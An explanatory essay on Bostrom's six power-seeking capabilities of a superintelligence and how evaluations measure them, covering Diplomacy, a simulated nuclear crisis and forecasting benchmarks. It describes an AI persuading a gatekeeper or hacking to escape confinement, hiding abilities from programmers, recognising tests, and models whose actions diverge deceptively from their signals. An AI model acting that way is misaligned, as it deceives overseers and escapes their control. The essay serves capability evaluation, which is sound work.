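# The capabilities of a superintelligent agent and how to assess them: strategy, persuasion, economic work, research and hacking

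## The six capabilities and what counts as superhuman

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) also lists six capabilities that would matter most if such a system sought power. The definition is deliberately limited to how well a system performs and how broadly. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human thinking, quotes Bostrom's qualification that the definition is neutral on how the system works inside and whether it has conscious experience. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi, are superintelligent only in a "domain-specific" sense, because neither is useful outside its games.

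The phrase "exceeds human performance" doesn't specify which humans. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires an artificial superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts, not just individual experts. The standard is the best performance that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve.

### Why a list and not a score

A single number covering all six capabilities would be convenient but could be hard to interpret. One formal candidate is the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical future AI that has an IQ of 6,455. An IQ of 130 is meaningful for a person because there are data on how people with that score do at school and at work. There are no such data for the AI, which might be a bundle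 of special-purpose tricks for solving IQ-test questions, with less general intelligence than an ordinary adult.

So Bostrom came at it from the other end. Chapter 6 of the book starts from a digital agent that, for some reason, wants control of the world, and works out which tasks it would have to be good at. There are six:

- Intelligence amplification: programming AI, research on enhancing cognition, and better methods for groups to work out what is true. A system with this skill could raise its own intelligence.
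- Strategizing: planning, forecasting, setting priorities, and analysis aimed at raising the odds of reaching a distant goal, including against intelligent opposition.
- Social manipulation: modelling people and groups, and persuading them. The uses run from recruiting human helpers, to talking a gatekeeper into releasing an AI that its developers keep confined, to moving whole states and organizations.
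- Hacking: finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems. This could get a system out of confinement, and it could also bring in stolen computing power and money, or control of infrastructure and military robots.
- Technology research: designing advanced technologies (Bostrom's examples are biotechnology and nanotechnology) and the path to building them. The payoff is military force, surveillance and, much further off, automated space colonization.
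- Economic productivity: whatever skills make intellectual work pay. Wealth buys influence, services and hardware.

The six capabilities were chosen because they are useful to a system seeking power, and many impressive abilities are of little use for that. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay on which AI milestones matter, argues that it makes no difference whether an AI can physically solve a Rubik's cube, because it can pay or persuade a person to do it. The list would make a poor theory of mental faculties. Its items overlap, since a good research director forecasts and a good hacker plans. "Economic productivity" is hardly a skill, since it covers anything that somebody will pay for. Memory, perception and language are missing, though all six capabilities depend on them.

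Social manipulation is on the list partly to correct the common stereotype of a superintelligent machine as a very clever nerd, good at mathematics but socially inept. Bostrom traces this stereotype to the computers we know and the people who are good at working with them. It might fit an early system whose main talent is improving AI, but it gives no reason to expect a mature system to lack social skills.

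Bostrom isn't sure whether a system could have some of the six capabilities and lack the others for long. A sufficiently large collective of human-like minds might be enormously productive but bad at strategy, and a specialized engineering AI might invent extraordinary things but have no other talents. He qualifies the second example, though, because such a machine would have to interpret what its users want, cope with malfunctions and obtain materials, which may require a wide range of ordinary intelligence. A system could also use one capability to acquire another.

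Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argued that if superintelligence is worrying because it would have the abilities needed to take over, then an AI with only those abilities is just as worrying. Anyone watching only for across-the-board superintelligence might miss such a system. Only the dangerous dimensions of intelligence need to be high, which answers the common objection that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions. It is therefore sensible to report a system's capability profile, which shows how strong it is in each capability separately.

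### Superpowers and the three comparisons

Bostrom calls a system's excellence at one of the six tasks a "superpower". An agent has the superpower in intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity only if its capabilities there substantially exceed those of the rest of global civilization combined. He is less precise about strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, where the agent's skill must be high compared with that of strategic rivals, the people it tries to influence, and computer security experts, respectively. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, applies the civilization-wide standard to all six, which slightly oversimplifies Bostrom's text but is more definite.

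Bostrom concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. This follows from the civilization-wide standard. If one agent's capability *a* is greater than *b* + *r*, where *b* is a rival's capability and *r* is everyone else's, then *b* cannot also be greater than *a* + *r*. The conclusion is less certain on the looser standard, since two systems could presumably both be far better at persuasion than their targets are at resisting it.

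The word "superhuman" can thus refer to at least three quite different comparisons:

- Above a typical professional. The system does the task better than somebody who does it for a living.
- Above the best human or team. No individual or organized group that anyone could put together does it better. *From AGI to ASI* sets its bar here, and so does *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, which is concerned with AI agents better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategy, the trade of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen.
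- Above the rest of civilization combined. This is the superpower.

Nearly every test of an AI system compares it with professionals or with the best team. A big win in either comparison doesn't show that the system is close to having a superpower. An AI that designed computer chips as well as the best team in the world and ten times as fast would far outperform that team. But ten teams' worth of output is a small part of what the world can do, because the world has many chip-design teams, along with the factories, suppliers and unwritten know-how that turn a design into a product.

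Tests also keep the agent's surroundings fixed. In a typical exercise, the defender doesn't call in help, and the people being persuaded don't talk it over with their friends. Resources also matter. When a commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* objected that a clever agent on a laptop with no money would hardly end humanity, the essay's author agreed, replying that strategic ability in the relevant sense always depends on the agent's situation. The agent is strategically superhuman only if it also has the means to act on the scale of the most capable human groups.

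The inference can also fail in the other direction. A system might outproduce the rest of the world without beating the best human at any single task, by running in enough copies. Bostrom's productive collective of human-like minds is an example. We can infer little about a system's total output from a quality score on one task without also knowing its speed, cost and number of copies.

The civilization-wide bar changes over time because "the rest of civilization" includes everybody else's AI. A hacking system that would have overwhelmed the world's defences in 2014 would face stronger ones once defenders have similar systems to find and fix the same flaws. Sotala makes the same point about biological attacks, where the skill an attacker needs to be dangerous depends on how good the world's defences are. So a model could have a superpower while only its developer has anything like it, then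 lose it when competitors catch up, even if the model itself stays the same.

People disagree about whether this is reassuring. Commenters on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* pointed out that if people with AI tools keep getting more capable, an AI might never surpass them. The author agreed that this could work in principle but didn't count on it, because most of what strengthens people, such as better tools and better ways of coordinating, would also be available to AI systems. The exceptions were changes to human biology and direct links between brains and computers. Much then depends on how far the leading system is ahead of the next best, which can't be measured by comparing the leading system with unaided people.

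### Does more intelligence bring more power?

All of this assumes that being much better at thinking makes an agent much more powerful. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) criticized Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom's evidence was that a comparatively small change in the brain had let humans dominate the planet. Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains but no dominion over mice. He also gave little weight to speed, since a machine that runs ten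 times as fast does nothing that a slower one couldn't do in ten times as long.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a mostly admiring review, collected related doubts from others. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is just a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that exponentially growing complexity might block AI progress, and that it might also explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, aren't superintelligent.

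The best answer to Davis is *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. It argues that an AI could have a decisive advantage over humans without being omnipotent, as humans do over chimpanzees. The argument also works if intelligence is a profile of abilities rather than a single quantity. In response to Davis's remark about speed, the paper argues that saving time is exactly the ability to worry about. Electronic hardware could in principle run about a million times faster than a brain, and at that rate a community of AI scientists no cleverer than human ones would get through roughly 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Elephants have no such advantage over mice, so comparing those two animals tells us little about AI.

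This seems right up to a point. MIRI also notes that if a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, somebody has to build it, and faster thinking may not speed up the construction much. So Davis's objection has more force against some of the six capabilities than others. Hacking happens largely inside computers, where a speed advantage applies almost in full. Technology research often has to wait for laboratory work. A persuader can hold a million conversations at once, but each one still moves at the pace of the person in it. How much power a given skill would bring is partly an empirical question that has to be settled separately for each capability.

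### From a list to a test

Nine years after Bostrom's book, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes listed nine dangerous capabilities to test for in actual models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) names cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. The paper's threshold for concern is far below a superpower. It counts a risk as extreme if it could cause, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

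Most of Bostrom's list appears in Shevlane and colleagues' list under other names. Hacking became cyber-offense, strategizing split into political strategy and long-horizon planning, and intelligence amplification became AI development. The main loss is economic productivity, which appears only as a detail of self-proliferation, where a model earns money to rent the computers it runs on. Technology research was narrowed to the kind that yields weapons. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out generally useful abilities, which is reasonable in a list of hazards but omits the most ordinary way to gain influence, doing work that people will pay for.

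Bostrom's table leaves out situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use. This is a serious omission for anyone running tests, since a model that recognizes a test can behave differently in it. The table also has no separate rows for deception or self-replication, although Bostrom does imagine an AI that hides its abilities from its programmers.

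Shevlane and colleagues also distinguished a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. Testers need this distinction, although Bostrom's list does not, because a system can easily have a capability without the matching propensity. Davis had argued that a master manipulator would have to understand human morality, and that getting it to follow that morality should then be no great technical problem. MIRI answered that a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. All six capabilities describe what a system can do, so a high score on any of them is no evidence that the system would try to seize power.

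Two more terms apply to every test. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools and extra training. A low score after little elicitation may understate the model's ability. Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them or measure further gains in ability.

The table below pairs each capability with a task that would reveal it. The last column gives the human baseline, meaning the people testers compare the system with and the conditions those people work under.

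| Capability | A task that would reveal it | Evidence that would indicate it | The right human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | Pursue a distant goal against opponents who adapt; forecast events nobody knows the outcome of yet | Repeated wins against opponents who have studied its play; more accurate forecasts over many months | Top players and forecasters with a proven record, given the same information and time |
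| Social manipulation | Change what people believe or do when they have something to lose | A shift larger than in a control group, still present weeks later, and visible in actions such as donating | Professional persuaders with a real incentive to win |
| Economic productivity | Complete whole paid projects, or run a business | Work that clients accept and pay for; profit after all costs | Experienced professionals with their usual tools; for a business, a competent firm |
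| Technology research | Solve an open problem, or design something that works | New results that specialists can check or a laboratory can reproduce | A specialist research group with a similar budget |
| Hacking | Break into an unfamiliar network with active defenders | A complete intrusion, from first foothold to final objective, without detection | Professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, with equal hours and tools |
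| Intelligence amplification | Make an AI system more capable, or cheaper to train | A measured speed-up of a real research programme, beyond isolated experiments | Research engineers at a leading laboratory with the same computing power |

Tests are most often too lenient in their choice of human baseline. Beating members of the public at persuasion, or students at penetration testing, is a much weaker result than the word "superhuman" suggests. The conditions matter as much as the people, because an expert given an hour and no tools can't work as they would for a client. Testers now also have to decide whether the humans may use AI. The humans should work without it if the aim is to find out what a model adds to human ability, but with it if the aim is to find out whether the model could prevail against real opponents, who will have AI too.

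Even the strongest result in any row would show only that a system outperforms professionals or the best team. Comparing it with civilization as a whole would take a different kind of evidence, such as the system's share of the world's research or economic output compared with the share everyone else produces with the help of their own AI.

Of the six capabilities, strategizing is the hardest to compare against a human baseline. The best strategists run countries, armies and large companies, and their plans take years to play out. Researchers can't enrol them in a trial or rerun history to see whether they were good or lucky. Shevlane and colleagues suggested forecasting competitions on world affairs and political negotiations as one substitute. Strategy games are another, because they compress a long contest into hours and can be replayed.

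## Strategy in Diplomacy and simulated nuclear crises

Good strategists do several things at once, and the final score of a game lumps them together. It is more informative to measure the parts separately:

- Modelling an opponent: working out what the other side wants, knows and is hiding. Researchers can check a player's beliefs against the hidden facts of the game.
- Predicting the next move: committing to a forecast before seeing what the opponent does.
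- Planning over many turns: giving something up now for a better position later.
- Forming and breaking alliances: finding partners whose interests overlap with one's own for the moment, and leaving them at the right time.
- Managing credibility: getting others to believe one's threats and promises, including some false ones. Comparing a player's words with its actions shows how far it can be trusted.
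- Adapting: noticing that an opponent has changed, and changing too.

The board game Diplomacy requires all six. Seven players, each running a European power just before the First World War, compete for territories called supply centres. Every turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once. One player's army can support another's, so everybody needs allies, but no promise is binding and only one player can win outright.

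### Cicero's wins at Diplomacy

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level while negotiating in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* explains why training a program by having it play against itself, the method behind the best chess and Go programs, wasn't enough. This method can in principle make a program unbeatable when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, but in a game that needs cooperation it can produce a strategy that makes no sense to human allies.

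Cicero used a language model to write messages and a planning module to choose moves. The planning module gave the language model an "intent", a pair of planned moves, one for Cicero and one for the player it was talking to. To produce it, the planning module predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversation so far. It then chose a move for Cicero and picked the other player's move that would help Cicero most, from those the player might plausibly make. The language model turned this pair into a message, such as a request for support for a move into Bulgaria. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Cicero redid the plan every time it sent or received a message.

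To predict the others, the planner assumed that each player *i* chooses a policy π*ᵢ* (a probability for each possible move) that maximizes

*uᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*) − λ · D_KL(π*ᵢ* ‖ τ*ᵢ*)

Here *uᵢ* is the expected payoff given everyone else's policies π₋*ᵢ*, τ*ᵢ* is what a human would probably do after that conversation, and D_KL measures how far the policy departs from τ*ᵢ*. The larger λ is, the closer the prediction stays to human habit and the less it depends on self-interest. A promise therefore shifted Cicero's prediction, but less if the player who made it would gain by breaking it.

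Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league with five-minute negotiation rounds, without telling its 82 opponents which games included an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents and about 14% for an equal split among the seven players. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. This is a strong result against keen amateurs in fast games. But Cicero considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, and did not model how they might affect its relationships with other players later in the game.

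*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether Cicero won by negotiating well, using 24 more games in which two to four humans played and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. The copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. The humans entered their intended moves before each round of talks, and the researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient hadn't planned the move but then made it. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, while Cicero succeeded in only 10.9% of its attempts. Humans also broke their commitments more often than Cicero did, although only about half of the broken commitments flagged by the detection software were real.

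Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, varying how much some of the copies could say. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the most useful form of communication added 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. So Cicero's wins came mainly from tactics. In the games with humans, however, the players knew a bot was taking part and may have been more guarded than the league players in 2022.

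Talk seems to matter more when people play each other. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. All eight correlated modestly with gains in supply centres, and discussing moves had the strongest correlation (*r* = 0.24). Eventual winners also used the tactics more than losers who held the same number of centres, so being ahead doesn't fully explain the talk. Cicero beat people at Diplomacy without being very good at negotiation, which many of them regard as the most important part of the game.

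### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Cicero was built for a single game, but researchers can now test general-purpose language models on strategy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any of these models play Diplomacy with full negotiation. The most detailed experiment of this kind, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), uses a different game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

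Both sides moved simultaneously, so each had to anticipate the other. A turn had four steps:

1. Reflection: the model assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting.
2. Forecast: it predicts the opponent's next action.
3. Signal: it publicly declares what it intends to do.
4. Action: it privately chooses what to do, which need not match the signal.

The model chose from a ladder of 30 options, shown to it as verbal descriptions. Each option had a number for scoring, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Returning to the starting line was 0, and a limited nuclear strike was 450. Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others could run to 40. The win–loss records here exclude games between copies of the same model.

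| Model | Open-ended | Deadline | All games | Average forecast error | Actions matching signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) | 8–4 (67%) | 85 points | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) | 6–6 (50%) | 97 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) | 4–8 (33%) | 149 points | 50% |

**Deception.** Payne measures deception by subtracting the signal's number from the action's number. A positive gap means the model did more than it had announced, and a gap of less than about 50 points counts as a match. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but exceeded them 70% of the time at middle levels, around the threshold for using nuclear weapons. Payne interprets this as a cunning strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it when the stakes are high.

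The numbers are less clear than that. Rungs at the bottom of the ladder are about 10 points apart, while those near the top are usually 100 or more apart. Announcing military exercises (40) and then launching a full-scale assault (80) would count as a match, but signalling a nuclear threat (350) and then carrying out a limited strike (450), one rung higher, would not. This spacing may explain some of Claude's apparent honesty at low levels. Payne's appendices are also inconsistent about when a signal becomes visible, but according to the most explicit passage, each side sees the other's signal only on the following turn. If so, a false signal couldn't mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied, though it could still affect the sender's reputation.

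Accidents can also produce a gap between signal and action, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. In one game GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On turn 19 it both signalled and chose 725, but an accident raised the strike to 1,000. Payne presents this as the model exploiting its reputation for restraint, although the model hadn't chosen 1,000.

**Prediction.** Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. These figures are hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as assuming that the opponent will repeat its last move. A model can also score well on average by predicting quiet turns while missing a decisive one. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was almost 4 points ahead on territory,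 with 5 needed for outright victory, and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won.

GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with deadlines, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to a third. Payne suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, GPT-5.2 could play to win but mostly didn't, so its 0% win rate in open-ended games reflects its propensity and is weak evidence of its capability.

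The deadlines came with different stories, though, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effects. In one deadline scenario, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that their regime faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this may just be following the prompt. The two reversals also overlap, because Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with deadlines.

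The biggest problem is the definition of winning. Territory generally moved towards whichever side escalated more, and a 5-point lead ended the game. These rules almost guarantee that restraint loses, and they let a leader "win" by starting a nuclear war that leaves both countries in ruins. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose one of the eight options for making concessions. The lack of concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming, is less puzzling because a concession would usually have lost territory and gained nothing in return. GPT-5.2 did badly under these rules in open-ended games, but many real governments would prefer the way it played them to the way Claude did.

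No humans played, so the experiment can't show whether any of the models is better at this than a person. All three models now have stronger successors. The experiment is most useful for its design, which requires a model to commit to a forecast and a public position before the outcome is known. A win rate alone doesn't provide this information.

### Where the chain breaks

In another of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "'crying wolf' behaviour may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but then predicted another threat and lost when GPT-5.2 launched a strike.

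Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for this kind of failure inside three open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. The models played repeated two-choice games, a variant of poker, and The Chameleon, a bluffing game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. The researchers trained probes, simple statistical tools that predict a hidden fact, such as an opponent's strategy, from a model's internal activity. They called this prediction an internal belief and compared it with the answer the model gave when asked.

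Their first finding is a gap between observation and belief. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the spoken ones in four of five comparisons, but they got worse when a model had to combine several steps of inference. They also stopped keeping up with the evidence. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another type plays it 40% of the time. Every time A appears, the odds on the first type should double:

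new odds = old odds × (0.8 / 0.4)

The researchers measured the correlation between the models' actual updates and the correct ones. For internal beliefs, it fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the two-choice games and by turn 3 of the other two.

The second gap is between belief and action. In about 95% of the two-choice games, the model would have earned more by making the best reply to its internal belief. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, got only about a third of the way from random play to perfect play. Writing the belief into the prompt changed what the models did but didn't reliably improve their results.

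These models are much weaker than the leading ones, and a probe may detect information that a model can't use. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about experiments like Payne's, which rely on written reflections and forecasts. A model's statements about its opponent may not accurately reflect the information it has, and perhaps neither determines its move.

Models make more ordinary mistakes in other games. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tested seven cheaper models and three short rule-based programs on a card game of auctions, bluffing and bargaining. One program, which tracks every card and estimates each player's money, ranked above six of the seven models, although the models had received the same information. The models overbid, bid against themselves, proposed trades when they had no money, and adapted poorly to their opponents' positions. They ran at low reasoning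 effort, so better elicitation might have removed some of these mistakes. Skill at one strategy game evidently doesn't carry over reliably to another, since Gemini 3 Flash, the only model that clearly beat all three programs, came last in Payne's tournament.

A win rate also depends on the system around a model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, Ekne (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of 32 timed games of the conquest board game Risk against three rivals, far more than luck would explain. Ekne then repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.1, and had the four models only plan while the same cheap model executed every plan. They won 10, 8, 8 and 6 games, which is consistent with equal strength. Much of Gemini's earlier lead therefore probably came from executing attacks effectively within the time limit rather than from better plans.

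The most direct comparison with people is in forming alliances. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified version of Risk with four players, secret objectives and private, non-binding deals. Forty students and faculty members played 82 games against AI opponents and won 41.5% of them. From the same starting positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% and a mix of six stronger and weaker models won 22.0%. The humans bargained harder than Gemini. They accepted 56% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with Gemini's 80%, and promised opponents military support about an eighth as often. They also kept fewer of their agreements. On a larger set of positions, a single instruction to deceive where necessary raised the mixed group's win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, which suggests that tests of a model's default behavior can considerably underestimate its strategic ability.

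### What a convincing test would need

A system's opponents should be experts with a stake in the result. O'Neill and colleagues' participants had learned the game for the study, and Cicero's league opponents had only five minutes a turn. The experts should also be able to study the system's past games, because people who had already played against Cicero were better at recognizing it and with more study might learn to exploit it.

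Tests of strategy should use unfamiliar rules, because language models have read a great deal of Cold War strategy and some of what looks like reasoning in Payne's transcripts may be recall. Payne defends the familiar setting because it lets the models use relevant knowledge without having to construct a nuclear crisis from scratch. He regards wholly novel states as a different test, and arguably one less relevant to policy. That is fair if the aim is to study crises. To measure strategic skill itself, testers could change the rules without notice, so that a memorized opening or a stock phrase about deterrence wouldn't help.

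Simulations should run long enough for early choices to help or hurt much later. A 12-turn crisis barely tests this, and the decay that Sobotka and colleagues measured within 10 rounds suggests that short games make models look more capable than they are. Even a 40-turn game is far shorter than a real political plan, which is one reason to test forecasts of real events as well.

Finally, the scoring has to separate skill from luck. At least one accident occurred in 86% of Payne's games, and in Diplomacy the choice of country mattered far more than anything Cicero said. Testers can reduce this noise by replaying each starting position with the players swapped. They also need many more games. Claude's overall record was 8 wins in 12. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would run from 35% to 90%, so it might be a mediocre player or a superb one. A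 player with exactly even chances would win at least 8 of 12 games 19% of the time:

(495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.19

The numbers in brackets count the ways of winning 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 games, out of 2¹² possible sequences. The reversals under deadlines are larger but come from even fewer games. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.06 for Claude's reversal and for GPT-5.2's.

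The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games. For a player who wins about half the time, it is roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), so reducing it to 5 percentage points takes about 380 games. Running that many games between models costs little. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid their Diplomacy players at least $70 for a three-hour game, and at that rate 380 games with one human in each would cost about $27,000. An AI company could easily afford that, but finding top players willing to play for a total of more than 1,100 hours would be harder.

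## Forecasting tournaments and the limits of long-range planning

Choosing between plans means judging how likely each is to work, so every strategy contains forecasts, even if they're unstated. Forecasting is the easiest part of strategy to measure. Researchers ask for the probability of an event that hasn't happened yet, wait, and compare the answer with the outcome. They don't need skilled opponents or a simulated world, and they can ask thousands of questions. A model can't have memorized the answers, because nobody knows them yet.

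### How much of a score is luck

The standard measure is the Brier score. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, define it for a yes-or-no question as

(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecaster who knows this and says so will average

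0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

Nobody can do better than 0.16 on such questions without learning something new about them. More generally, a forecaster who states *f* when the true chance is *p* will average

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the forecaster's error and the second is luck. Someone who says 0.7 in this example averages 0.17, which is only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster. The better forecaster's expected lead would exceed the 95% margin of error only after about 250 independent questions of this kind.

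But the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster could find out. Suppose ten events each look 80% likely to somebody who follows the news, but further research would show that five are 95% likely and five are 65%. Doing the research lowers the best achievable average from 0.16 to about 0.14. How much a more intelligent forecaster can gain therefore depends on how much useful information others have missed.

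In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligence in the near term, think that most of the remaining error is "irreducible" and that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy.

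### ForecastBench and the parity finding

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test of this prediction. It has two kinds of questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events. Software generates dataset questions by filling in a template from a public database, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters give separate probabilities for up to eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead.

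In July 2024, superforecasters, people with a track record of unusually accurate forecasts, answered 200 of the questions. Their median forecast clearly beat the best of the 17 language models that Karger and colleagues tested. Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did about as well as the median forecast of the general public.

Later systems have answered different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour forecasters who got easier ones. The leaderboard therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that for market questions this estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster who submitted that price would get an adjusted score of zero, and a negative score is better than the market's. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored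 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

The published figure is a "Brier Index", on which 100 is perfect foresight and always saying 50% earns 50:

Index = (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*)) × 100

*C* is the average difficulty of all the market questions. It rises as harder questions join the pool, which lowers everyone's index, so only scores from the same day are comparable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions in April 2026. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed.

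By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability.

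A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a *p*-value of 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Differences this large would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters, but the tests don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which is more impressive than doing well on dataset questions, where forecasters can do well by looking up figures and computing historical frequencies. The Forecasting Research Institute said that the overall results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

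Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, disputed the finding in *Not So Fast* because the Forecasting Research Institute had compared improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and did little updating, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained instead that the comparison is unfair to AI, because the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any one member. Both complaints are reasonable, since the human benchmark is probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster but less accurate than a team of them working together.

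The age of the human forecasts could also bias the result in either direction. Superforecasters today have better tools than in 2024. But if market prices have become more accurate since then, they are harder to beat in 2026 than they were for the humans in 2024. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### Copying the market price

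Everyone who answers a ForecastBench market question on the main leaderboard can see a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system could do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated that copying the price unchanged would score an index of 70.93 in August 2026. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price they reached 68.1, which is still below the score for copying it. Of 527 AI and human entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the large number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.017) beat the price most clearly. Dominus considers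 it fair to test these two separately because others had singled them out beforehand.

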